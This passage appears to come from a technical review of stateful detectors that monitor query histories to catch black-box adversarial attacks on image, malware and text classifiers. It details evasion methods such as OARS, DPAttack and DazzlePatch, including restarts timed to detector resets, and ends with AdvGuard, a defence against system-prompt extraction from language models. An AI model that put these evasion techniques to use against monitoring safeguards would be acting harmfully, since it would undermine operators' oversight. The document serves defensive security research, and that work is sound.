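Blacklight flagged none of the queries, which is unsurprising because noise of 0.025 is about ten times as wide as an attacker needs on ImageNet, according to the rough calculation for Blacklight's fingerprint. On 1,000 ImageNet images, the binary-search version reduced the classifier's accuracy from 67.9% to zero with an average of 603 queries. The version with a feature network reduced it to 1.4% with 148 queries, but that network was trained on ImageNet too, which makes the attack partly a transfer attack.

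The noise also ends up in the finished examples. If every value of an ImageNet picture changes by 0.05, the picture moves by 0.05 × √150,528 ≈ 19.4. The binary-search examples moved by 33.1 on average, so a typical one exceeds the usual budget of 0.05 per value. The other version stays below 19.4, but its noise alone changes nearly 5% of the values by more than 0.05. Hong and colleagues set no budget for their attack and only tried to keep the distance small, so their results don't show that it beats Blacklight within the usual budget.

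A cloud in which most images fool the classifier is much harder to find than one in which 10% do, the share that the Blacklight tests required. In a separate test on ImageNet with p at 90%, the narrowest noise was 0.10, and the examples moved by 41.8, or about 27 brightness levels per value. The attack needed about 33 counts per image, each with at least 500 noisy copies, for a total of more than 16,000 queries.

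Lee, Fang and Chang, in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, object that the attacker has to find the cloud by repeatedly sending similar inputs, which existing detectors would probably flag. In the measurements, however, Blacklight flagged none of these queries. The objection is more plausible for newer detectors. Fifty noisy copies of one image form the kind of dense group that QPA looks for. AdvQDet's encoder learned to ignore changes of up to 8 brightness levels, and noise of 0.025 is 6.4 levels. Neither paper tests the attack on QPA or AdvQDet.

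### Noise in a very short attack

*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents DPAttack, which adds noise to a much shorter search. The attack derives its first direction from the frequencies in the picture, without sending a query. It then flips the direction of change for groups of neighbouring pixels and keeps the flips that bring the decision boundary closer.

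Liu and colleagues allowed 100 queries against Blacklight and counted any detected run as a failure. Without added noise, the two versions of DPAttack succeeded on 22% and 24.5% of images, and Blacklight detected more than three quarters of the runs. With noise, Blacklight detected none, and the success rates rose to 41% and 43%. Blacklight detected at least 95% of runs for each of six rival attacks, but those attacks apparently had no added noise. They also report that DPAttack matches the binary-search version of the certifiable attack with smaller changes and far fewer queries.

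The length of the attack may matter more than the noise. Against an undefended ImageNet classifier, DPAttack succeeded on 37% of images within ten queries, although this was with a setting chosen because its average results were good. Against four commercial image-labelling services, it succeeded on 67% to 100% of images, using 13 to 38 queries on average. QPA passes a group to its neural network only when the group has more than 15 queries, so a ten-query attack would be over before that stage, though Liu and colleagues didn't test QPA.

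### Three detectors that had withstood OARS

*On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, from the CVPR computer-vision conference in June 2026, examines QPA, AdvQDet and a third detector, GWAD. Ali and colleagues write that the papers on all three detectors had claimed a 0% success rate for OARS against them. For QPA, that is true on ImageNet but not on CIFAR-10.

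GWAD (Gradient's Watch Adversarial Detection), published in 2025, subtracts each query from the next and measures the angle between successive differences. It collects these measurements in a histogram that covers about 256 queries, and a trained classifier checks whether the histogram resembles that of a known attack.

All three detectors have limited memory, so the operator has to empty it from time to time, but none had been tested against an attacker who starts again with new random choices after each reset. The GWAD paper had not tested attacks that limit the largest pixel change, and the QPA paper had tested only one. The AdvQDet paper had not specified how often the operator should remove old entries.

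Ali and colleagues assume an attacker who sees the classifier's scores and, as usual, may send any picture during the search. But their budgets for the finished example don't always match those the detectors' designers chose.

The GWAD paper limits the L2 distance between the original and altered images to a tenth of the original's L2 norm, ‖x′ − x‖₂ / ‖x‖₂ ≤ 0.1. Ali and colleagues ran the ordinary Square Attack against GWAD on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with up to 8,000 queries each. When each pixel value could change by up to 0.05, the attack succeeded on 99.8% of images, but only 14.9% of the images yielded an adversarial example within GWAD's limit. When each value could change by only 0.01, the attack succeeded on 63.8% of images, and nearly all of those examples met the limit. The 63.8% success rate is therefore the fair measure of GWAD's failure, and it still shows that GWAD is far from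 completely robust.

At the larger budget, GWAD flagged only 0.7% of the queries, probably because the attack ends too soon. In AdvQDet's tests on CIFAR-10, Square Attack needed an average of 17 queries, which fill only 7% of a 256-entry histogram. When Ali and colleagues reduced the histogram to 16 entries, GWAD flagged 36% of the queries, but the attack still succeeded on 99.5% of images.

Square Attack also got past QPA. When it could change each value by up to 0.05, it succeeded on 32.5% of 200 ImageNet pictures in one run of up to 700 queries, although QPA flagged 98% of the queries. When the limit was instead a straight-line distance of 0.5 or 1.0, it succeeded on only 1%. Ali and colleagues attribute the gap to the measure of distance, but the budgets also differ greatly in size. Changing every value by 0.05 gives a straight-line distance of 19.4, so the second test probably allowed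 far less distortion.

QPA's designers had mostly used a normalised straight-line budget of 0.05. If they normalised it as Li and colleagues did for Blacklight, by taking the root mean square change per value, then any example that changes no value by more than 0.05 also meets their limit. In that case, the results at 0.05 are a fair test of QPA, but the results at larger budgets are not.

Changing many squares at once made the attack stronger. With 150 squares per query, QPA flagged only 17% of the queries, and the attack succeeded on 59.5% of images in one run. Changing that many squares alters the texture of most of the picture, which probably changes the local patterns that QPA's hash records.

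AdvQDet was much harder to evade. The ordinary Square Attack succeeded on 4.5% of images, always on its first query, before any search had taken place. OARS with Square Attack succeeded on none, even after five runs.

### How DazzlePatch works

DazzlePatch, the new attack by Ali and colleagues, changes the part of the picture that doesn't need to stay the same during the search. It keeps the centre of the target picture and gives it a new border for every query:

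1. The attacker collects host pictures. Ali and colleagues took 993 photographs of snowmobiles and snowploughs from a public collection and used each at most once per run.
2. The attacker cuts out the centre of the target, 160 by 160 or 170 by 170 pixels of a picture of 224 by 224. This core covers 51% or 58% of the area.
3. Square Attack alters the core, within the budget. The attacker pastes the core into a new host picture and sends the result. Only answers to undetected queries guide the search.
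4. After the first wrong label, the attacker continues until the classifier is more confident in its mistake.
5. At the end, the attacker puts the target's own border back. The finished picture now differs from the original only in the core.

The fourth step is necessary because the border also affects the classifier's answer. If the classifier gives the altered core a wrong label with a probability of 51% when a snowy landscape surrounds it, restoring the original border could easily bring back the correct label. In a test on AdvQDet, DazzlePatch succeeded on 21% of images with this step and on 13.5% without it.

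Against AdvQDet, the attacker also sends each version of the core with three different borders and adds up the results, so the search favours changes that work regardless of the border. A run of 700 queries therefore tests about 233 versions of the core.

The border has to show something recognisable. With random noise around the core, AdvQDet flagged 99.6% of the queries and the attack succeeded on 5% of images, because the encoder ignores noise and responds to the core. Better host pictures also lowered detection. In a run of 900 queries, AdvQDet flagged 97% when the host pictures were enlarged CIFAR-10 images and 45% when they were full-size photographs.

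A larger core is more likely to keep its wrong label when the original border returns, but it also makes the queries more alike. In the first runs, AdvQDet flagged about 42% of queries with the smaller core and about 66% with the larger one.

### Restarts and larger budgets

Ali and colleagues ran each attack repeatedly with new random choices, and assumed that the store was empty at the start of each run. An image counted as beaten once any run had succeeded on it. They raised the budget when further runs brought little progress. The table shows the share of the 200 ImageNet images beaten so far, with each run limited to 700 queries.

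| Detector | Runs so far | Largest budget so far | Square Attack, many squares | DazzlePatch | DazzlePatch, detector with random cropping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QPA | 1 | 0.05 | 59.5% | 34.5% | – |
| QPA | 5 | 0.05 | 67.5% | 54.5% | – |
| QPA | 10 | 0.07 | 88.0% | 77.0% | – |
| QPA | 15 | 0.09 | 96.0% | 87.5% | – |
| AdvQDet | 1 | 0.05 | 14.0% | 21.0% | 11.0% |
| AdvQDet | 5 | 0.05 | 23.0% | 34.5% | 20.0% |
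| AdvQDet | 10 | 0.05 | 24.5% | 39.0% | 21.5% |
| AdvQDet | 16 | 0.07 | 31.0% | 54.0% | 35.0% |
| AdvQDet | 22 | 0.09 | 49.0% | 75.5% | 49.0% |

DazzlePatch isn't needed against QPA, because the simpler attack did better at every stage. But the new borders cut detection to between 1% and 4% of queries, which would help an attacker who loses an account at each detection. In the first run, DazzlePatch would trigger about 18 detections per image against QPA and about 280 against AdvQDet.

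The AdvQDet paper used a budget of 0.05. At that budget, DazzlePatch's success rate was 39% after ten runs, or up to 7,000 queries. Progress had nearly stopped by then, with the tenth run beating only 1 image, compared with 42 in the first run and 9 in the second. Of the 151 images that DazzlePatch eventually beat, 73 needed a budget of 0.07 or 0.09, which allows changes of about 18 or 23 brightness levels.

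The Square Attack column shows how well random guessing works against AdvQDet. The detector flagged 99.7% of the attack's queries, so the attacker got only about two answers per run, too few for a search. The attack therefore amounted to trying two random patterns on each image in every run, and after 22 runs at rising budgets it had beaten 49% of the images. After ten runs at a budget of 0.05, DazzlePatch was 14.5 percentage points ahead of such guessing.

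Restarting also takes time. QPA empties its store every 24 hours, so an attacker who waits for each reset needs at least four days for five runs. AdvQDet has no reset schedule, so the time needed for 22 runs is unknown. An attacker with more host pictures might not need to wait, because each run could use new borders, but the core would still resemble the one from earlier runs. Ali and colleagues didn't test this.

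They acknowledge that success is limited at the original budget and that larger changes may not be acceptable on every kind of data. They leave attacks on services that return only labels to future work. The borders should hide those queries equally well, but an attacker couldn't tell from labels alone whether a new version of the core had made the classifier more confident in its mistake.

### Cropping, and matches between different classes

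A defender can weaken DazzlePatch by cutting away the border. Ali and colleagues combined AdvQDet with random resized cropping, which takes a random part of each incoming picture and enlarges it. The attack's success rate after ten runs fell from 39% to 21.5%, and its success rate after all 22 runs fell from 75.5% to 49%.

The attacker can adapt to cropping as well. With a core of 130 by 130 pixels, 20 borders for each version of the core and a limit of 5,000 queries, DazzlePatch succeeded on 17% of images in one run, up from 11%. Cropping makes the attack considerably harder but doesn't stop it. Ali and colleagues don't report how often cropping changes the answers honest users get.

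They also measured how often AdvQDet matches pictures from different classes. At the threshold its designers used for ImageNet, 58% of great white shark pictures matched pictures of something else, compared with 6% of lemon pictures. In a collection of skin photographs, 97% of the pictures of basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, matched pictures of harmless conditions. If the system responds to a match by returning the stored answer for the earlier picture, a cancer patient could get the result for somebody else's harmless mole. AdvQDet's designers had not tested it on these skin photographs, and Ali and colleagues suggest that retraining might help, although AdvQDet was meant to work without it.

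### A detector that tests the order of the answers

The detector that Lee, Fang and Chang published in June 2026 addresses near-duplicate queries from honest users, such as camera stills. Its loose similarity check flags many of these, and it then examines the classifier's probabilities to decide which groups of queries belong to an attack. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so the probabilities should drift over time. Lee, Fang and Chang expect the probabilities for honest users' near-duplicates to vary without any pattern. The operator can run this test even if users see only labels.

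The first phase resembles Blacklight's fingerprint, but uses coarser brightness steps, of 80 levels each, and some random rounding. It takes 45 windows from a CIFAR-10 picture or 75 from an ImageNet picture and looks for matches with earlier groups of queries. The threshold is 33 matching windows for CIFAR-10 and 7 for ImageNet. The paper says the windows are chosen at random, but presumably the detector chooses their positions once and keeps them secret. If it drew new positions for every query, even two identical pictures would share few windows.

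The second phase begins when a group has at least 15 queries. The detector takes the label of the first query and follows the probability of that label through the group. It then applies the Ljung-Box test, which measures whether values in a series depend on the values before them:

T = n(n + 2) · Σₖ ρₖ² / (n − k)

Here n is the number of queries and ρₖ is the correlation between the series and a copy of itself shifted by k places. The detector reports an attack if a series with no pattern in its order would have less than a 2.5% chance of producing a T at least this large.

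Suppose the probability of the label "cat" falls from 0.90 to 0.62 over 15 queries, by 0.02 each time. The correlation between the series and itself shifted by one place is 0.8. If the test uses only that shift, T is 15 × 17 × 0.64 / 14 ≈ 11.7. Fewer than one in a thousand series without a pattern would reach this value, so the detector reports an attack. If the same 15 probabilities arrived in a random order with a correlation of 0.1, T would be about 0.2 and the group would pass.

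Lee, Fang and Chang mixed the first 50 queries from each of five attacks with 5,000 ordinary pictures and 2,000 camera stills. On average, the detector found all the attack queries on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It needed up to 20 queries to identify an attack on CIFAR-10 and up to 45 on ImageNet. DPAttack, which they didn't test, often finishes in fewer queries.

Their 6% false positive rate is the average share of flagged ImageNet queries that were honest. The share was 9% for the Boundary Attack on ImageNet, and the average for CIFAR-10 was zero. Blacklight's much higher rates came mostly from camera stills. If the ImageNet mixture contained 1,000 attack queries, a 6% rate would mean that about 64 of the 7,000 honest pictures, or 0.9%, were falsely flagged.

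A second test used whole sequences of 50 queries. For each data set, the detector flagged none of the 100 sequences of successive camera stills and none of the 100 sequences of noisy copies of one picture. Blacklight flagged nearly all the camera sequences. The new detector's result is almost too good, because a 2.5% threshold should produce about five false alarms among 200 patternless sequences if all of them reach the second phase. Other cameras may be harder to handle, because the probabilities could drift without an attack at dusk or while a lorry slowly crosses the picture.

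To save memory, the detector keeps a limited number of groups (at most about 50 in the experiments) and discards those that have gone longest without a new query. On a busy service with many cameras, near-duplicate images from legitimate users could fill the memory and cause the detector to discard a slow attack's group before it reached 15 queries.

### How far the new detector has been tested

In a small experiment by Lee, Fang and Chang, OARS produced no adversarial examples against their detector. It also failed against Blacklight on CIFAR-10 in that experiment, so its failure is weak evidence for either detector. The results don't support their claim that OARS produces adversarial examples against their detector only with so much noise that the attack loses its purpose.

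The argument about noise also overlooks the difference between the queries and the finished example. OARS needs extra noise in its search queries to get past the first phase, but the attacker doesn't have to leave that noise in the final image. The noise protects the classifier only if it makes the answers useless to the attacker, and showing that would take a larger experiment with a well-tuned attack.

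The random rounding may have caused OARS to use too little noise without making evasion harder. For HopSkipJump on ImageNet, OARS set the noise to 18 brightness levels instead of 20 because the rounding sometimes let two similar queries pass by chance. An attacker could make this error less likely by sending more copies at each step of the binary search.

Lee, Fang and Chang tested OARS against only the first phase, and they tested no attack built to defeat the second. Since the second phase can only clear groups that the first has flagged, the complete detector is at best as hard to evade as the first phase alone. An attacker who knows about the second phase could try to hide the drift, for instance by sending noisy copies of the original between the useful queries. With a method such as NES, the attacker can also shuffle the queries within each round, because their order doesn't affect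 the gradient estimate.

Lee, Fang and Chang built a new attack on Blacklight to show why their own detector adds randomness. For each query, the attack picks one random value in every block of 20 or 50 values, depending on Blacklight's window length, and raises or lowers it by a full quantisation step. Li and colleagues had tried similar pixel changes without success. Lee, Fang and Chang combined theirs with the Boundary Attack and report that the result evades Blacklight in its recommended settings. They show one finished example but give no success rate. The evasion is credible, since two queries altered this way should share only a few per cent of their windows, but one example is too little evidence that the attack's search usually works.

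Lee, Fang and Chang don't test DazzlePatch either, although they foresee an attacker who keeps the important part of a picture and varies the background. Their first phase may be good at catching it, because at least a third of the windows in an ImageNet picture would lie entirely inside a core of 160 by 160 pixels. When DazzlePatch sends the same core with three different borders, about ten of the 75 windows should still match after the random rounding, which is above the threshold of 7. An attacker could avoid this by changing the core for every query, but would have to change most of it each time, which makes it harder to refine a promising version.

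## Detectors for malware, text and other inputs

Most of the attacks described so far change many pixel values slightly without visibly changing the picture. Programs and sentences don't allow such changes. A program either calls a given system function or doesn't, and a single new word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. An attacker therefore has to make fewer, larger changes, and a detector needs a different measure of similarity.

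### What counts as a small change to a program

Many malware classifiers describe a program by a long list of ones and zeros, each recording whether the program has a certain feature, such as a permission, a call to a system function or a network address. *MalProtect* (Rashid and Such, 2023) uses lists of 10,000 to 58,975 features. The usual measure for images, the largest change to any single entry, is useless here because it equals 1 whenever any entry changes. *MalProtect* instead counts the entries that differ, which is called the ℓ0 distance.

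The attacker must also keep the program working. In the Android data, an attack may add or remove network addresses but may only add permission requests. In the Windows data, it may only add features. Rashid and Such undo every change that breaks these rules. They apply the rules to the feature list and don't build the altered programs. They cite an earlier study in which just over 60% of examples made this way ran as expected.

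Attacks designed for images fail under these rules. The Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump and ZOO never evaded the classifier, because undoing the forbidden changes also undid the attack. An attack that copies features from harmless programs into the malware evaded the same classifier more than 80% of the time.

In each round, this attack adds one feature and then a random number of others, from none to all of those available, rather than moving in small steps. It usually needs 100 queries or fewer.

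### MalProtect's six scores

MalProtect, the detector that Rashid and Such built, keeps the last 10,000 queries from all users in one store. As each new query arrives, the oldest one drops out, so the store never becomes empty. The detector computes six scores for the new query:

| What the score measures | How MalProtect computes it |
|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest stored query | (average distance in training data − this distance) / average distance in training data |
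| Most features shared with any stored query | (shared features − training average) / training average |
| Number of features, against training data | (number − training average) / training average |
| Number of features, against the store | (number − C) / C |
| Reconstruction error, against training data | (error − largest training error) / largest training error |
| Reconstruction error, against the store | (error − C) / C |

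C is the mean over the stored queries plus three standard deviations. The reconstruction error comes from an auto-encoder that compresses a feature list and then reconstructs it. The auto-encoder learns from legitimate programs, so it should reconstruct unusual combinations of features poorly.

Suppose that programs in the training data have 50 features on average, and that two of them typically share 20 and differ in 60. An attacker has sent a version with 90 features and now adds 30 more. The new query differs from the earlier one in 30 features, so the distance score is (60 − 30)/60 = 0.5. The two share 90 features, so the second score is (90 − 20)/20 = 3.5. If the attacker had added 60 features instead, the distance score would be 0, but the second score would still be 3.5. Rashid and Such included the second score because an attacker can make queries less alike by adding code that does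 nothing, but has to keep the features that do the harm.

They describe the scores as lying between 0 and 1, although the formulas don't ensure this. Programs that aren't part of an attack can also score highly, because the nearest of 10,000 stored programs will usually be much closer than an average pair.

MalProtect therefore passes all six scores to a decision model instead of applying a threshold to each one. The model is trained to recognize what the scores look like during an attack. One version uses logistic regression, which multiplies each score by a learned weight and converts the sum into a probability. The other uses a small neural network. Rashid and Such trained both on more than 1,000 sets of scores from simulated honest and attack traffic.

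When the decision model reports an attack, the service answers "malware" instead of refusing the query. The classifier would often give that answer anyway, so the attacker can't easily tell that the detector has reacted. OARS, the method that learns from a detector's refusals, would get a much less useful signal. But a false alarm does more harm when the service answers "malware" than when it refuses the query, because it tells an honest developer that a clean program is malicious.

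### Tests against earlier detectors

Rashid and Such tested MalProtect with six classifiers that already had another defence against adversarial examples. They compared it with PRADA, a version of the 2019 detector that had no encoder, and a simple rule that flags two queries if they differ in fewer than 10 features. Against the earlier detectors, an attacker who saw only the verdicts evaded both the detector and the classifier more than 60% of the time in most cases. The highest rate against MalProtect was about 18%. MalProtect detected the attack after two to seven queries, depending on the data set.

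A stronger attacker had the classifiers' training data and copied the features most common in harmless programs. The table shows this attacker's success rate, averaged over the classifiers.

| Detector | AndroZoo (Android) | SLEIPNIR (Windows) | DREBIN (Android) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 94% | 91% |
| Fewer than 10 differences | 57.5% | 43.8% | 71.3% |
| PRADA | 46.9% | 19.3% | 62.0% |
| 2019 detector, no encoder | 37.5% | 50.3% | 69.9% |
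| MalProtect, better version | 13% | 5% | 6% |

The figures for no detector are peak values, so they may not be strictly comparable with the three rows below them.

The test conditions put the earlier detectors at a disadvantage. The attack can add hundreds of features at once, so a limit of 10 differences will often miss it. The 2019 detector averages the distances to 50 neighbours. Many of these neighbours are unrelated programs until the attacker has sent about 50 queries, and many of the attacks are over by then. Rashid and Such treat the 10-feature rule as similar to Blacklight, but they didn't test Blacklight's fingerprint.

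Rashid and Such also measured how much each score influenced the decision. The reconstruction error against training data mattered most on every data set, ahead of the similarity scores. That error depends only on the new query, so MalProtect could compute it without storing any queries. Much of its success may therefore come from recognising unusual programs one at a time. They don't report a test without the query store, which would have shown whether this is so.

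### False alarms and an attacker who knows the design

To measure false alarms, Rashid and Such sent each detector more than 1,000 queries, 10% to 90% of them adversarial examples. The false positive rates of MalProtect and the 10-feature rule stayed close to that of the classifier alone. PRADA's rate was much higher on nearly all the data sets, which makes its 19.3% on the Windows data less impressive. The 2019 detector had a high rate on the Android data.

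The test used a random selection of harmless programs. On a real service, a developer might submit every new build of the same app, and thousands of people might submit the same popular one. These queries would get the highest possible distance score or close to it. The decision model might still classify them as harmless because their reconstruction error is normal, but the test doesn't show whether it would.

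The adaptive attacker in the paper knows exactly how MalProtect works. In each round, it adds fewer features and removes some that are safe to remove, so that its queries look more normal and less alike. With up to 500 queries per attack, these changes didn't significantly raise the success rate and sometimes lowered it. Rashid and Such suggest that the attacker was removing the same harmless features that were meant to fool the classifier.

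This is only moderate evidence that MalProtect is secure. The attacker knows the auto-encoder but doesn't use it to choose features, and the test covered only the Android data and one classifier. Blacklight also withstood fixed strategies like this one before OARS evaded it.

The store is also small for a busy service. The hypothetical service with 10 million queries a day would fill a 10,000-query store in about 86 seconds, so a slow attacker's earlier queries would soon disappear. Rashid and Such acknowledge this possibility but consider it less practical, partly because the attacker would have to know the size of the store. A larger store would be slow to search, because MalProtect can already take 0.4 to 0.6 seconds per query and the time grows in proportion to the number of stored queries. At that rate, searching a full day's traffic would take at least 400 seconds per query.

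Storage is a smaller problem, although the paper's figure of 0.08 megabytes for 10,000 queries can't be right. That is 8 bytes per query, the size of a memory address and far too little for a list of features. An uncompressed list of 58,975 ones and zeros takes about 7.4 kilobytes, so 10,000 queries would take about 74 megabytes.

### OARS against IIoT-SDA

IIoT-SDA, which Esmaeili and colleagues published in 2022, protects a malware classifier for industrial devices. As Feng and colleagues describe it, the detector arranges a program's byte codes into a grid resembling a grayscale image. A neural encoder turns the grid into a point, which the detector compares with the 11 nearest points from the same account. If the new point is too close to them, the detector refuses the query. The design keeps a separate store for each account, as the 2019 detector does, and refuses queries, as Blacklight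 does.

Feng and colleagues ran their six attacks against it on 100 programs, with a perturbation budget of 0.2. The unmodified attacks stopped at the first refused query. The middle column gives the results when the attacker replaced refused queries with new random ones but didn't tune the distance between queries.

| Attack | Unmodified | Redrawing only | Full OARS | Mean queries, full OARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
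| NES | 10% | 10% | 97% | 3,924 |
| Square Attack | 57% | 97% | 100% | 615 |
| HopSkipJump | 0% | 35% | 100% | 985 |
| QEBA | 0% | 21% | 100% | 675 |
| SurFree | 91% | 91% | 98% | 455 |
| Boundary Attack | 0% | 11% | 30% | 398 |

The SurFree result is the most damaging for the detector. SurFree succeeded on 91% of the programs without any adaptation, and those runs averaged 210 queries without a single refusal. Attackers could therefore have evaded the detector before OARS existed.

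The OARS results show that an attacker can evade IIoT-SDA's measure of similarity, but not how many of the altered grids correspond to malware that still works. The attacks changed the grid as if it were a picture, and the query-blinding tests rotated it by up to 10 degrees. Few programs would still run after that. Rashid and Such found that HopSkipJump and the Boundary Attack never succeeded once they had to keep the malware working, though they tested a different kind of classifier.

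### Synonyms and edit distance

For text, Blacklight first converts the input into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and then computes a fingerprint from these numbers as it would from pixels. Li and colleagues claimed that this detects every attack by TextFooler on film reviews from the website IMDB. TextFooler works in two steps:

1. It removes one word at a time and queries the classifier, to find out which words matter most.
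2. It replaces the important words with synonyms, one after another, until the classifier gives a wrong label.

TextFooler's first step alone can produce 200 queries for a 200-word review, each missing a single word, so the queries resemble one another as much as those of an image attack. Feng and colleagues tested Blacklight against TextFooler on 100 samples, using a classifier based on the language model BERT, and found that it cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 0%.

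They then adapted OARS to text. The attacker tunes the edit distance instead of the width of the noise. Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another, so the distance between "cat" and "carts" is 2. The attack succeeded 78% of the time and changed 20% of the words on average.

In a 200-word review, that is 40 words. A reader would probably notice so many changes, and some might alter the meaning. If a positive review no longer reads as positive, the classifier isn't wrong to give it another label. Feng and colleagues call the result preliminary and leave reducing the changes to later work. They don't report how often Blacklight rejects legitimate texts, such as form letters or reviews that quote the same passage.

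### Making a classifier do another job

Some attackers don't want a wrong label for one picture. In adversarial reprogramming, the attacker makes somebody else's model perform a different task and so gets the computing power without training or running a model. Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming*, studied an attacker who uses an ImageNet classifier to sort medical pictures. The attack has three parts:

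1. The attacker assigns six ImageNet classes to each medical class. Tench, goldfish, electric ray and three kinds of shark, for instance, stand for one type of skin lesion.
2. The attacker shrinks each medical picture to 200 by 200 pixels and surrounds it with a frame 12 pixels wide, to fill the 224 by 224 pixels that the classifier expects.
3. The attacker adjusts the pixels of the frame until the classifier answers with one of the six fish whenever the picture shows that lesion.

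The same frame has to work for every picture. Without access to the model's weights, the attacker estimates a gradient for each training picture from many slightly noisy copies, much as NES does, and averages the estimates over a batch. With 45 to 65 copies per picture, the reprogrammed classifiers reached 77% to 80% accuracy on skin lesions and eye scans.

Zheng and colleagues used the 2019 detector with a new encoder and set the threshold to flag 0.1% of ordinary ImageNet pictures. It detected the attacks 779 to 2,266 times, or 83% to 97% of the maximum its design allows. An attacker who first prepares the frame on a substitute model needs to send the target only 5 or 10 noisy copies of each picture. This attack reached similar accuracy and triggered 73 to 461 detections, or 68% to 89% of the maximum. The University of Cambridge puts the price of an American phone verification at 26 cents.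 If each detection required a new account, 73 detections would cost the attacker about $19 and 2,266 would cost about $590.

The real number of detections may be much higher. The reported query totals match a single pass over the test pictures, but the procedure in the paper makes ten passes over a larger training set. For the eye scans with 45 copies each, this procedure would require about 1.4 million queries instead of 110,400. Zheng and colleagues don't explain the difference.

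The results for the substitute model also suggest a problem with false alarms. With 5 noisy copies per picture, at most 5 of a query's 50 neighbours can be versions of the same picture in a single pass, so at least 45 must show different patients. Yet the detector reacted at 68% to 85% of the maximum rate. It seems to have flagged the queries largely because framed medical pictures resemble one another. If so, it might also flag an honest customer who sends only eye scans.

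On the other hand, this resemblance could help to detect reprogramming after the search has ended. An adversarial example needs no more work once the attacker has found it, but to use a reprogrammed classifier, the attacker must keep sending pictures with the same frame. Zheng and colleagues didn't test detection at this stage. They also didn't test an attacker who tries to avoid the detector, which they name as the main limitation of their work. Their attacker's noisy copies differ from the picture by less than a tenth of a brightness level per value, so they are much closer together than the copies NES makes.

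### Searching for a language model's hidden instructions

Attackers also use automated search against language models. Some attacks refine their requests over many attempts until the model outputs its system prompt, the hidden instructions developers often give it about its role and limits. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) applies query-history detection to this problem. Its system, AdvGuard, uses only the queries. A classifier first checks each query individually and blocks obvious requests for the system prompt. AdvGuard then links similar remaining queries in a graph, much as the 2024 detector QPA does with images, but it compares sentence embeddings instead of image hashes and keeps a separate graph for each session. If it classifies a group of linked queries as an attack, it blocks the new query before it reaches the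 model.

Judging whole groups matters even more in conversation, where people naturally rephrase a question or ask for another version of an answer.

Nayan and colleagues tested AdvGuard on four families of attack and five kinds of honest traffic. It detected 91% to 100% of the attack queries, with a false positive rate of at most 3.4%, and added 33 milliseconds per query. When they left one family of attacks out of the training data and tested on it, AdvGuard still detected 99.98% on average. QPA's designers trained and tested it on the same attacks, so this result is better evidence that such a graph can reveal an unfamiliar attack. AdvGuard also resisted two attacks that adjust their requests to the model's answers, with exact copies of the system prompt leaking in at most 1% of cases. But neither attack was designed to evade AdvGuard, and the study excludes attackers who work together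 from several accounts.

A false positive rate of 3.4% is high for a conversation. If it applies to each query independently, a person who sends 20 messages has about a 50% chance of being refused at least once. In the tests with longer honest conversations, the rate was between 1.3% and 3.4%.

Similar wording is a less useful clue when somebody splits a harmful task into many harmless-looking questions. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) presents a set of test questions for this problem and finds that detectors that judge one prompt at a time perform poorly, while those that follow a user's whole stream of queries "show promise".

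Model theft raises a similar problem, because the thief can ask about many different subjects. *Let Them Steal* (2026) describes a detector that adds up a suspicion score over a session and reacts when the score reaches 0.6. It raised no false alarms for the simulated honest users, but the heaviest of them, who asked for one definition after another as if preparing for an exam, came close to the threshold, with a 95th-percentile score of 0.57.
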